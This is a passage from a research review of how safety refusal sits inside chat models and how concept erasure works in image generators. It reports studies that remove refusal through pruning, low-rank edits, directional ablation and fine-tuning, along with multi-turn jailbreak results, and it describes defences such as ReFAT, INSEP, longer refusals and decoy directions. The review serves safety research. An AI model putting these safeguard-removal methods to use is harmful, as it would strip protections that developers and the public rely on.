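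The better-aligned models could therefore still refuse late in a reply, but they mostly lacked a cue to do so. Safety training had taught them to refuse at the start of a reply, and the inserted markers recreated that situation partway through. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' account of where the training acts. It also shows that models can keep recognizing harm much later in a reply, even when the training's changes are confined to the first few tokens.

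### Few weights or small changes

Refusing a request takes ordinary abilities too, such as understanding the request and writing a grammatical reply. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, therefore looked in two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter to refusal but not to much else. One of their methods scores each weight by

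$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\,\right]$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on an example reply. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed one score from refusals of harmful requests and another from answers to ordinary ones, then removed weights that ranked high on the first but not on the second.

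Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights ended nearly all refusal. The model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. A second method removed directions from the output of each weight matrix instead of single weights:

$$W'=W-(I-\Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W$$

The matrix $\Pi_s$ projects onto the output directions that matter most for refusals, and $\Pi_u$ onto those that matter most for ordinary answers. The edit uses both projections and acts on the output side, like directional ablation in the weights. It is very close to CASE's erasure edit, which applies its two projections in the opposite order. Changing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) ended most refusals. In one case, the edited model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and its accuracy stayed at 0.58.

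These figures exclude everything that refusal has in common with other abilities, so they don't measure the full share of the model that refusal uses. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusals, including those that ordinary answers also need, accuracy fell to about 0.35. They also counted the edit as successful whenever a reply contained no refusal phrase, regardless of the reply's content.

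Freezing weights chosen for their importance to refusal did not preserve it during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the 7B model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. The figure was still 94% when the researchers repeated the training with 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Changing a few weights can end refusal, but fine-tuning can evidently also end it by changing many others.

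Safety training may itself make small changes all over the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019, produce less toxic language. They relied on the fact that the output of an MLP is a sum of vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Each value vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. The key $k_i$ determines how strongly an input $x$ activates $v_i$. This activation, $\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$, is close to zero when $k_i\cdot x$ is clearly negative. Some of GPT-2's value vectors made insults and obscenities more likely.

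After DPO, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its toxic vectors had barely changed. Weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic vectors less. For a made-up example, suppose a toxic vector has the key $(1,0)$ and the residual stream is $(3,2)$, so their product is 3 and the vector is active. Shifting the residual stream by $(-6,0)$ makes the product $-3$, which leaves the vector unchanged but almost inactive. To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues strengthened the response of seven toxic vectors, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

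A follow-up study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found this explanation incomplete. It took models that had not undergone DPO and set the activations of their 256 most toxic vectors to the levels seen after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the drop had other causes. The two results are compatible, because turning up a few toxic vectors may be enough to bring toxic language back even if turning them down explains little of how it went away. Both results are only indirect evidence about refusal, since GPT-2 is not a chat model and avoiding toxic words is a simpler task than declining a request.

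### Refusal in the middle layers

Another way to locate refusal is to copy weights from one model into another. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) started with two models and a version of each that had received further safety training. They copied parts of each safer version into the original model and counted how many refusals carried over.

Most of the larger test used a 28-layer DeepSeek model and 100 harmful requests that only its safer version refused. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. The MLPs in these models have several times as many weights as the attention layers, which may explain some of the difference. Among blocks of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals. A search that added one block at a time also chose this block first for both models on all three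 benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that refusal is concentrated in the middle layers. Layers 8 to 11 restored only 13 of the 100 refusals on their own, and the next best block restored 11. The first half of the network, which includes them, restored 24, while the second half restored 44. The blocks also interacted. A combination of six restored 64 refusals, and adding the seventh and last block reduced this to 61. In the other model, no single block restored more than 2 of 30 refusals.

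Copying the MLP weights also transferred some wrongful refusals. Of 100 harmless requests that the safer DeepSeek version wrongly refused, the model with all the copied MLP weights refused 33. Zong and colleagues conclude that wanted and unwanted refusals are hard to separate at this level.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusal can also fail in a model that still recognises a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They computed the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at the last of the template markers that follow it. When they left out the markers, Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

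Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so a model's mistakes help separate them. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last marker, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that activations at the end of the request mainly represent whether it is harmful, and those at the last marker mainly represent whether the model will refuse.

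Zhao and colleagues then tested the two directions by steering a model along each. They followed harmless requests with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model would normally answer with "no". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", but steering along the refusal direction did not. The first result is more convincing because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret because "no" is both the correct answer and a natural way to refuse.

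In the same study, fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Some prompts that got around refusal weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. A detector built on the harmfulness signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated classifier. These models could therefore stop refusing harmful requests and still tell them from harmless ones.

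### From detection to behaviour

Evidence that a model recognises something can be misleadingly easy to find. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied political censorship in nine open models. A linear classifier trained on 48 prompts separated politically sensitive questions from others perfectly in every model. But the same method separated questions about food from questions about technology just as well, and it even separated prompts with randomly assigned labels. An activation in one of these models has 4,096 numbers, which is enough to divide almost any 48 prompts into two groups.

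A fairer test is to leave one topic out of training and see whether the classifier recognises it. Accuracy on the omitted topics averaged 93.8 to 100% across eight models, while random labels gave about 50%. The models therefore represented political sensitivity in general, but their responses to it differed. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 18.8% of a smaller Chinese set. Frank calls the learned link between detecting a topic and responding to it "routing", and argues that alignment training mainly changes this link.

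Routing does not always lead to refusal. Two Qwen3.5 models refused none of the 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, yet an automated judge gave their answers the maximum score for following the Chinese government's line. Counting only refusals would not have detected this behavior.

Frank's interventions support the argument less well. He reports that ablating the political direction produced accurate answers in three of four models. But human raters judged 53% of the ablated replies accurate, compared with 47% before ablation, a difference of two replies out of 32. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, most ablated replies gave the wrong event or date. The political and safety directions were also nearly at right angles in four of the five models compared, so censorship may work differently from refusal of harmful requests.

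The evidence for harmful requests is more direct. The base models tested by Arditi and colleagues responded to harmful text along the refusal direction but did not refuse. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2 could individually distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads was less effective at ending refusal than removing weights chosen by the two importance scores. Much of the model's information about harm apparently did not produce its refusals.

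The link to refusal can also depend on the form of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues traced the loss of refusal on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects to the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions the model usually refused in open form, adding that instruction cut the probability of the word that starts most refusals from about 0.5 to 0.05. Adding only the answer options did not have this effect. The model answered these questions correctly about as often as ones it never refused, so it already had the knowledge to answer them.

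The probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, whereas in open questions the refusal built up gradually from layer 11. The researchers suspected that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled ten attention heads that promoted the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. The competition therefore explains part of the effect in this model, but refusal recovered only slightly, and in Qwen3-8B it didn't recover at all.

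A model that answers a multiple-choice question instead of refusing has not always failed on safety, since a single letter helps a user much less than a full explanation. A good score on such a test is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but only weak evidence of whether it would refuse an open-ended request.

### Small changes and reliable behaviour

A small change can still be reliable. A program can reject every wrong password with one line of code. Anyone who can edit the program can delete the line, but that doesn't help someone without that access guess the password. Llama-2 7B's predictions differed from the base model's mainly in the first few tokens, yet in ordinary use it gave harmful replies to at most 1.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

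A model's resistance to prompts can also improve separately from its resistance to changes in its weights. The training on interrupted harmful answers made Llama-2's refusals much harder to bypass through its inputs and sampling settings, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models reliably refuse harmful requests that users make directly, but do worse when a user spreads the request over several turns. On five benchmarks of such conversations, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 59.9% safe replies and Qwen3-8B averaged 46.1%.

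Ma and colleagues tried to use shallowness instead of removing it. They trained each model to begin its reply with a short assessment of what the user wants and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. Safe replies rose to 90.4% for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen. They remained least common in conversations written by human testers, at 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen. The models also refused more of the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but look dangerous. Llama's refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%.

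The researchers then compared the trained model with an untrained one that had the same instructions. The two models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference faded over the rest of the reply. Training still mainly affected a short stretch of text, but it made the model much harder to defeat through conversation. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. Someone able to alter the model's output as it wrote could therefore still switch the safeguard off, but a user who can only send messages cannot do this directly.

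## Making refusal and erasure harder to undo

A developer who wants refusal or erasure to last can train the model against the methods that undo it. Such training also tests whether refusal is easy to delete only because ordinary safety training does nothing to prevent it. If so, a model that learns to refuse without its refusal direction should keep refusing after that direction is removed. The test also has to check that the model still handles ordinary requests, because a broken model would produce little harmful text too.

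### Training with the refusal direction missing

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first looked for what different attacks on refusal have in common. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests in three chat models and compared the activations before and after each successful attack. All four kinds shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. They then repeated the successful attacks while resetting the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, and almost all of the attacks failed. Arditi and colleagues had not included this test in their study of adversarial suffixes.

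If many attacks remove the same component, training can imitate them all by removing it. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the disturbance $\delta$ that most weakens refusal, then trains the weights $\theta$ to withstand it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; z_\theta(H_x+\delta)\Big]$$

$H_x$ stands for the activations on a harmful request $x$, and $z_\theta$ measures how strongly the model favours a refusal over a compliant answer. The inner search can take thousands of model runs for one attack. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search with affine ablation, which resets a request's refusal component to the harmless average. It uses the average because setting the component to zero damaged the models in early trials. For every training batch, ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction from random samples of requests, applies the ablation to the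 harmful ones and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The model therefore has to learn to recognise harm from the rest of its activations.

ReFAT training cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%, according to the summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. A later test by Brugere and colleagues was much less favourable. They trained eight chat models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using ReFAT and six other defences, and then attacked them. Five of the eight scored worse with ReFAT than with no defence on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. In Qwen2.5 7B, ReFAT lowered the average harm score after ablation from 0.80 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attack instead supplied a compliant opening for the reply, ReFAT raised the score from 0.10 to 0.53.

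Brugere and colleagues think that this kind of training protects only against the direction it removes, and that an attacker can estimate another direction from the finished model. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReFAT keeps re-estimating the direction as the model changes. ReFAT's published settings may also work poorly on some models. When the researchers searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the combined score of one rival defence rose from 0.46 to 0.76.

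### Longer refusals

Most chat models refuse in a sentence or two of stock phrases. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. The researchers used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and then gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

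They then estimated a new refusal direction in each trained model and removed it from the weights. They chose the candidate direction that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions and scores on MMLU.

| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
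| Llama-2 7B, longer refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The protection is large, and before ablation the protected models scored only about a point lower on MMLU. But the refusal rates come from an automatic judge that labelled replies safe or unsafe, so a damaged model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped would presumably count as refusing. The main comparison is with the original chat models, not with models fine-tuned on the same requests and short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from extra safety training rather than from the length of the refusals. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

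Their explanation for the result also has a problem. They point out that ablation reduced the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless requests less in the trained models. In the original Llama-2, the distance fell from 112.0 to 83.3, and in the trained version it fell from 74.6 to 61.0. But distance alone can't explain why refusal survived, because the original model still had the larger distance after ablation, yet refused far less often.

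### Making the direction hard to estimate

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, tries to leave an attacker with nothing useful to estimate. Let $m_h$ and $m_b$ be the average components of harmful and harmless requests along the current difference in means, and $s_h^2$ and $s_b^2$ their variances. INSEP trains the model to reduce

$$d=\frac{(m_h-m_b)^2}{s_h^2+s_b^2}$$

If the two groups have averages of 5 and 1 and variances of 1, $d$ is $16/2=8$. Halving every activation would quarter both the squared gap and the variances, leaving $d$ at 8, so the model cannot improve its score just by shrinking its activations. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 with the same variances, $d$ falls to 0.08. The two groups then overlap almost completely along that direction, and removing it takes away little of what distinguishes them.

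At each training step, INSEP picks the requests in a batch that are easiest to separate, recomputes the direction and updates a small low-rank addition to the weights. A model could satisfy this objective by no longer recognising harm, so other loss terms preserve its original refusals and ordinary answers. Another term trains it to refuse after a compliant opening.

In Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP reduced the harm score after ablation from 0.80 to 0.05. The most effective attack on the defended model, an automated search over many possible edits, scored 0.17, compared with 0.85 without the defence. Over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the MMLU score did not fall. Across all eight models, the combined score averaged 0.80 for INSEP, 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for no defence.

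The combined score multiplies safety by the worst of three measures of normal behaviour and by the share of MMLU accuracy that remains. The formula is this strict because a model can score well on safety while refusing many harmless requests. After latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, Llama-3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of the harmless test requests.

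The comparison favours INSEP in some respects. One of the five attacks supplies a compliant opening, which only INSEP was trained to resist. The attacks also mostly estimated the direction from requests similar to INSEP's training data, though INSEP held up against one attacker with separate data. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. The second omission matters more for the question of depth. INSEP weakens the signal in a difference in means, but the model still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones somehow, and a search guided by its behaviour might find what it uses.

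*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that hides refusal without needing to embed it more deeply in the model. It adds a strong false signal to a finished model, so that an attacker removes that signal and leaves refusal in place. The defence cut the success rate of one attack on Llama-3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

A defence against one kind of tampering may not protect against another. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a test on Llama-3.1 8B of defences designed for harmful fine-tuning. Ablation, using the best of 96 attempts, still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time against these defences, compared with 99% without any. The paper also compares five pairs of older and newer open models itself, and finds no uniform trend towards resistance. After direction-based removal, the newer models kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points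 more.

### Erasing the inputs that restore a concept

Adversarial erasure follows the same plan as ReFAT, but after erasing a concept it searches for prompts or learned tokens that bring the concept back, and trains against those as well. RECE does this with closed-form edits, while STEREO and AdvUnlearn use fine-tuning. STEREO suppresses the whole subspace spanned by the tokens it finds, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder on optimised attack prompts.

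*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested these and ten other methods by erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test prompts named the erased concept, referred to it indirectly (such as a jockey at a racetrack), or asked for a neighbouring concept such as donkeys. The table gives averages over the five concepts. The last two columns show how well the edited model still drew other things, with the unedited model set to 100.

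| Method | Concept appears when named | Concept appears with indirect prompts | Neighbouring concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100.0% | 58.7% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | 0.6% | 3.0% | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0 | 70.8 |

STEREO, which had also resisted text searches in the tests by Lu and colleagues, almost eliminated the erased concepts but also removed most neighbouring concepts. When it erased horses, it moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer further than those for horses. AdvUnlearn preserved far more of the neighbouring concepts, but indirect prompts recovered the erased concept more often.

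These methods train the model against inputs that bring an erased concept back. Further training can also bring the concept back, and an edit that blocks every known prompt may not stop this. Meta-unlearning (2025) aims to prevent relearning, but it was not among the thirteen methods in this comparison.

### Aligning the text encoder

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) blocks prompts differently, by training the text encoder to give a prompt containing the concept nearly the same representation as a matched harmless prompt. For nudity, the harmless prompt describes the same scene with the person dressed. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of representation apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A further loss keeps the harmless representations close to their original values, and the image generator is left unchanged.

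Let $R_c$ be the probability that a prompt from the concept set still produces the concept, and $R_a$ the same probability for harmless prompts. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$$

The quantity $d_{\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference that any classifier in a suitable class can achieve between the share of concept representations it flags and the share of harmless ones it flags. If the best classifier flags 55% of the concept representations and 50% of the harmless ones, then $d_{\mathcal H}=0.1$, and the concept can appear at most 5 percentage points more often for the concept representations than for the harmless ones. This guarantee covers the average over a given set of prompts, so an unusual prompt may still produce the concept.

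On Stable Diffusion 1.4, three collections of adversarial prompts produced nudity 92.6% of the time on average. TEA reduced this to 1.1%, about the same as AdvUnlearn's 1.4%, and had slightly better image quality. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. The two alternatives tested on that model only reduced it to about 25%, but they preserved image quality better.

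TEA and INSEP both make two groups of inputs hard to separate, though for opposite purposes. TEA is meant to leave the generator with no sign that the prompt asked for the concept. INSEP must leave some sign of harm in the activations, because the model still has to refuse.

TEA trains the encoder and leaves the generator frozen, so its resistance to prompts is also little evidence that the concept has been removed from the generator. Putting the original encoder back restores the original model exactly, which means the generator can still draw the concept. Farashah and colleagues also leave resistance to relearning as an open question.

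### Replacing the layer behind the encoder

BLOCK puts the edit just after the text encoder instead. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, observed that Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity (which predicts an image piece by piece rather than denoising it) all pass text through a narrow layer before it reaches the generator. They replace that layer with a transcoder, a small network that learns to give the same output by combining a few features from a large dictionary:

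$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The TopK step keeps only the 32 largest entries of $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one feature's contribution to the output. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features active for the concept's name and overwrites their columns, so that the name produces the output of an empty token.

Suppose the name activates one feature at strength 2, and the empty token activates another at strength 3. BLOCK replaces the first feature's column with 1.5 times the second feature's column, so the name then contributes $2\times1.5=3$ times the second column, just as the empty token does. This also changes any other word that activates the first feature, so the method depends on features that belong to only one concept.

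The table compares BLOCK with UCE by the share of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased style or object.

| Model | Style, unedited | Style, UCE | Style, BLOCK | Object, unedited | Object, UCE | Object, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 94.3% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| FLUX | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% | 95.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | 95.6% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
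| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

BLOCK erased more in every case except objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UCE removed them about twice as thoroughly. UCE also did more damage there, with 82.2% of other objects still recognisable compared with 93.0% after BLOCK. The classifier recognised the requested style in fewer than a third of images from the unedited FLUX, so UCE's style removal score of 67% on that model reflects almost no erasure.

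BLOCK's advantage grew when the researchers erased up to ten concepts one after another. Errors compound across repeated closed-form edits, whereas BLOCK overwrites the same columns whether it erases the concepts together or in sequence. But BLOCK depends on what its dictionary has learned. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder with only five of ten styles, the removal score was 71% on those five and 53% on the rest.

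Kumar and colleagues argue from the architecture that the edit persists under white-box access, because the transcoder is part of the model and nobody can simply detach it as they could an added filter. Their robustness tests used adversarial prompts, which still succeeded 25 to 37% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5, down from 58 to 67% before the edit. They did not fine-tune the edited models to see whether concepts returned. When a model's original weights are public, the original layer is available too, so the edit is no more persistent in this sense than one made with UCE, which edits the weights directly.

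### What hardening costs

Computing time is one of the smaller drawbacks of most of these methods. TEA trains in about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and does not slow generation. BLOCK takes 11 to 101 minutes to train its transcoder for a new model and about a second or less to erase each concept, and it adds 0.17 to 0.60 seconds to the generation of each image. UCE takes a few seconds to prepare and half a second or less per concept, and it does not slow generation, although it used more memory than BLOCK in the same tests. AdvUnlearn takes more computation because it searches for attack prompts during training.

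For chat models, ReFAT avoids most of the computation such a search requires, and INSEP trains only a small addition to the weights. *Decoy Direction Optimization* notes that most defences against ablation still need a separate training run for each version of a model, and some also need new data or simulated attacks. A company that releases many versions would have to repeat this work for each one, then check each for over-refusal.

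The damage to other behaviour is harder to reduce with a better algorithm. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on five concepts, and none both kept the erased concept out of more than 90% of images and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. They argue that this reflects a general limit on erasure.

### The limit from overlapping concepts

The argument treats a concept as a region of activation space, made up of the activations at one cross-attention layer for all prompts that produce the concept. Wang and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the fraction of the erased concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. They let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept, and $\gamma$ a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts' prompts on average. Their theorem is

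$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The constant $L$ is an assumed upper limit on how much the probability of the concept changes when an activation moves by one unit. After the edit, a prompt that reliably produced a horse must do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its activation has to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the region, then by the proof the edit must disturb them in proportion to $\kappa$. With invented values of $L=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the minimum average movement is 7.6 for $\kappa=0.8$ and about 2.4 for $\kappa=0.25$. Perfect erasure without disturbing the other concepts is impossible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero.

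Overlap alone does not justify the last step. Suppose donkeys are one of 100 other concepts, and they alone share 80% of the horse region. Moving that region might then affect about 1% of the other prompts, not 80%. The full proof adds a regularity assumption, so the bound is proven only for cases that satisfy it. The theorem also bounds changes in activations, not in pictures. A donkey's activation could move some distance and still produce a good donkey, because $L$ sets only an upper limit on how much that movement changes the picture.

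The experiments are therefore important evidence in their own right. Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from samples and found that STEREO did more damage to neighbours where the overlap was greater:

| Erased concept | Estimated overlap $\kappa$ | Neighbours preserved by STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

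The order matches the prediction, but STEREO destroyed two thirds of the castle's neighbours despite the low overlap, so much of its damage must have another cause. Across five more concepts and four methods, the average preservation score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimated overlap also depends on the denoising step. For castles it was 0.77 at step 10 and 0.27 at step 25, although the ranking of concepts stayed much the same.

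The researchers could not measure $\kappa$ reliably in FLUX, but ESD produced the same pattern of damage there, preserving 36 to 41% of neighbouring concepts and over 95% of unrelated ones. All the tests concerned objects, so it is unknown whether artistic styles, people or nudity follow the same pattern.

### Whether refusal has a similar limit

For a chat model, the closest equivalent of a donkey is a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. If such a request produced exactly the same activations as a harmful one, no training on top of those activations could make the model refuse only the harmful one, so over-refusal would be unavoidable.

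Over-refusal often rises with stronger safety training. It more than tripled in Qwen3-8B when Ma and colleagues trained the model to assess each request before replying, and latent adversarial training produced the 86% figure in Llama-3.2 1B. But INSEP increased over-refusal only slightly in Qwen2.5 7B, which suggests that the trade-off can be mild. Refusal may also be an easier task than erasure. A model can decline a request without losing any of the knowledge needed to answer similar ones, as long as its activations still distinguish them. Erasing horses from an image generator, however, can impair its drawings of donkeys, because drawing a donkey uses much of what the model needs to draw a horse.

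Overlap with general abilities affects refusal differently, because anyone who removes the safeguard also gets a less capable model. Training Llama-2 to give longer refusals lowered its MMLU score by about one point. Ablating the refusal direction in the trained model lowered the score by another 4.6 points and made 11% of replies incoherent, whereas ablating it in the original model lowered the score by 0.7 points and left every reply coherent. Among the candidate directions that Abu Shairah and colleagues tried, those that removed more refusal also tended to do more damage. In Qwen2.5 3B, though, ablation lowered the trained model's MMLU score by only half a point, and the model still refused 90.9% of harmful questions. Refusal can evidently survive ablation without being closely tied to the knowledge that MMLU tests.

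## Models that contain both mechanisms

Newer systems increasingly combine chat models, where refusal is found, with image generators, where concept erasure is used. Some image generators now use a language model to process the prompt, as Qwen-Image-2.0 does with Qwen3-VL. If that language model has had safety training, the image generator may inherit some of its effects. Unified multimodal models produce both text and images. Some generate both as sequences of tokens, while others generate text token by token and images by diffusion. A unified model can therefore refuse a request in text while still being able to generate the requested image.

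Safety training for text does not seem to carry over fully to pictures. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 15 such models. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of requests for a picture and 6.2% of requests for text. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 44.0% and 36.4%. The picture and text tests used different requests, which may explain part of the gap.

When GPT-5 refused to write something, it mostly declined in its own words, but every image refusal from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 came from the surrounding system blocking the request. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters may be responsible. That would put the safeguard outside the image model, as in the first public version of Stable Diffusion.

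### Steering a picture with a direction

The method that researchers used to find refusal directions also works inside image generators, where it finds something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, applied it to two diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a named celebrity in one and an unnamed woman in the other. From a block (layer) in the middle of the network, they took the vectors of the text tokens that differed and added them up. This gave $x_i^-$ for the unwanted concept in pair $i$ and $x_i^+$ for the safe one. The steering vector is the average difference, rescaled to a chosen length $\ell$:

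$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i^+-x_i^-\big),\qquad v_{\text{steer}}=\ell\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This is a difference in means, like the refusal direction. The method adds it to every text token in several early and middle blocks, at every denoising step, and leaves the weights unchanged.

The researchers chose the middle block after adding random noise to one block at a time. Noise in an early block ruined the whole picture, noise in a middle block changed the subject, such as whose face appeared, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. But adding the vector only in the middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 lowered a celebrity detector's score only slightly, from 0.602 to 0.547. Adding it in the early blocks as well lowered the score to 0.020.

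The table compares steering with three weight edits on FLUX.1. The scores come from automatic detectors, and lower is better. The last column gives the average score across four collections of adversarial prompts.

| Method | Celebrities | Nudity | Nudity, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.613 | 0.359 | 0.224 |
| UCE | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.209 |
| ESD | 0.059 | 0.239 | 0.071 |
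| Concept Ablation | 0.192 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Semantic steering | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.025 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, steering reduced the nudity score less completely, from 0.739 to 0.220. The quality of unrelated pictures fell slightly on both models. Li and colleagues showed that steering had an advantage over the weight edits only on FLUX.1, because they did not compare the two methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

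The vector represents a change of concept, not a decision to refuse. These two generators encode prompts with CLIP and T5, which are not chat models trained to decline requests, and steering makes them produce a different image. Adding a refusal direction to a chat model, by contrast, makes it refuse any request. The safe prompt determines what the new image is, so the safe concept plays the same role as the anchor in concept erasure. Different vectors, for example, turned Monet's style into pixel art, photorealism or monochrome.

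### Where a fixed vector fails

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, including those that were already safe. Suppose an unwanted concept has an average activation of $(5,1)$ and its safe replacement has an average of $(1,4)$. The vector from the first to the second is $(-4,3)$. Adding it moves a typical unwanted activation to the safe average, but it also moves a harmless activation already at $(1,4)$ to $(-3,7)$. Subtracting the refusal direction from a chat model's activations has the same drawback on harmless requests.

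Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) proposed Conditioned Activation Transport to avoid this. At each steered layer, the method averages the activations $z$ over all tokens to get $\bar z$, then computes

$$z'=z+\alpha\,C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z)-\bar z\big)$$

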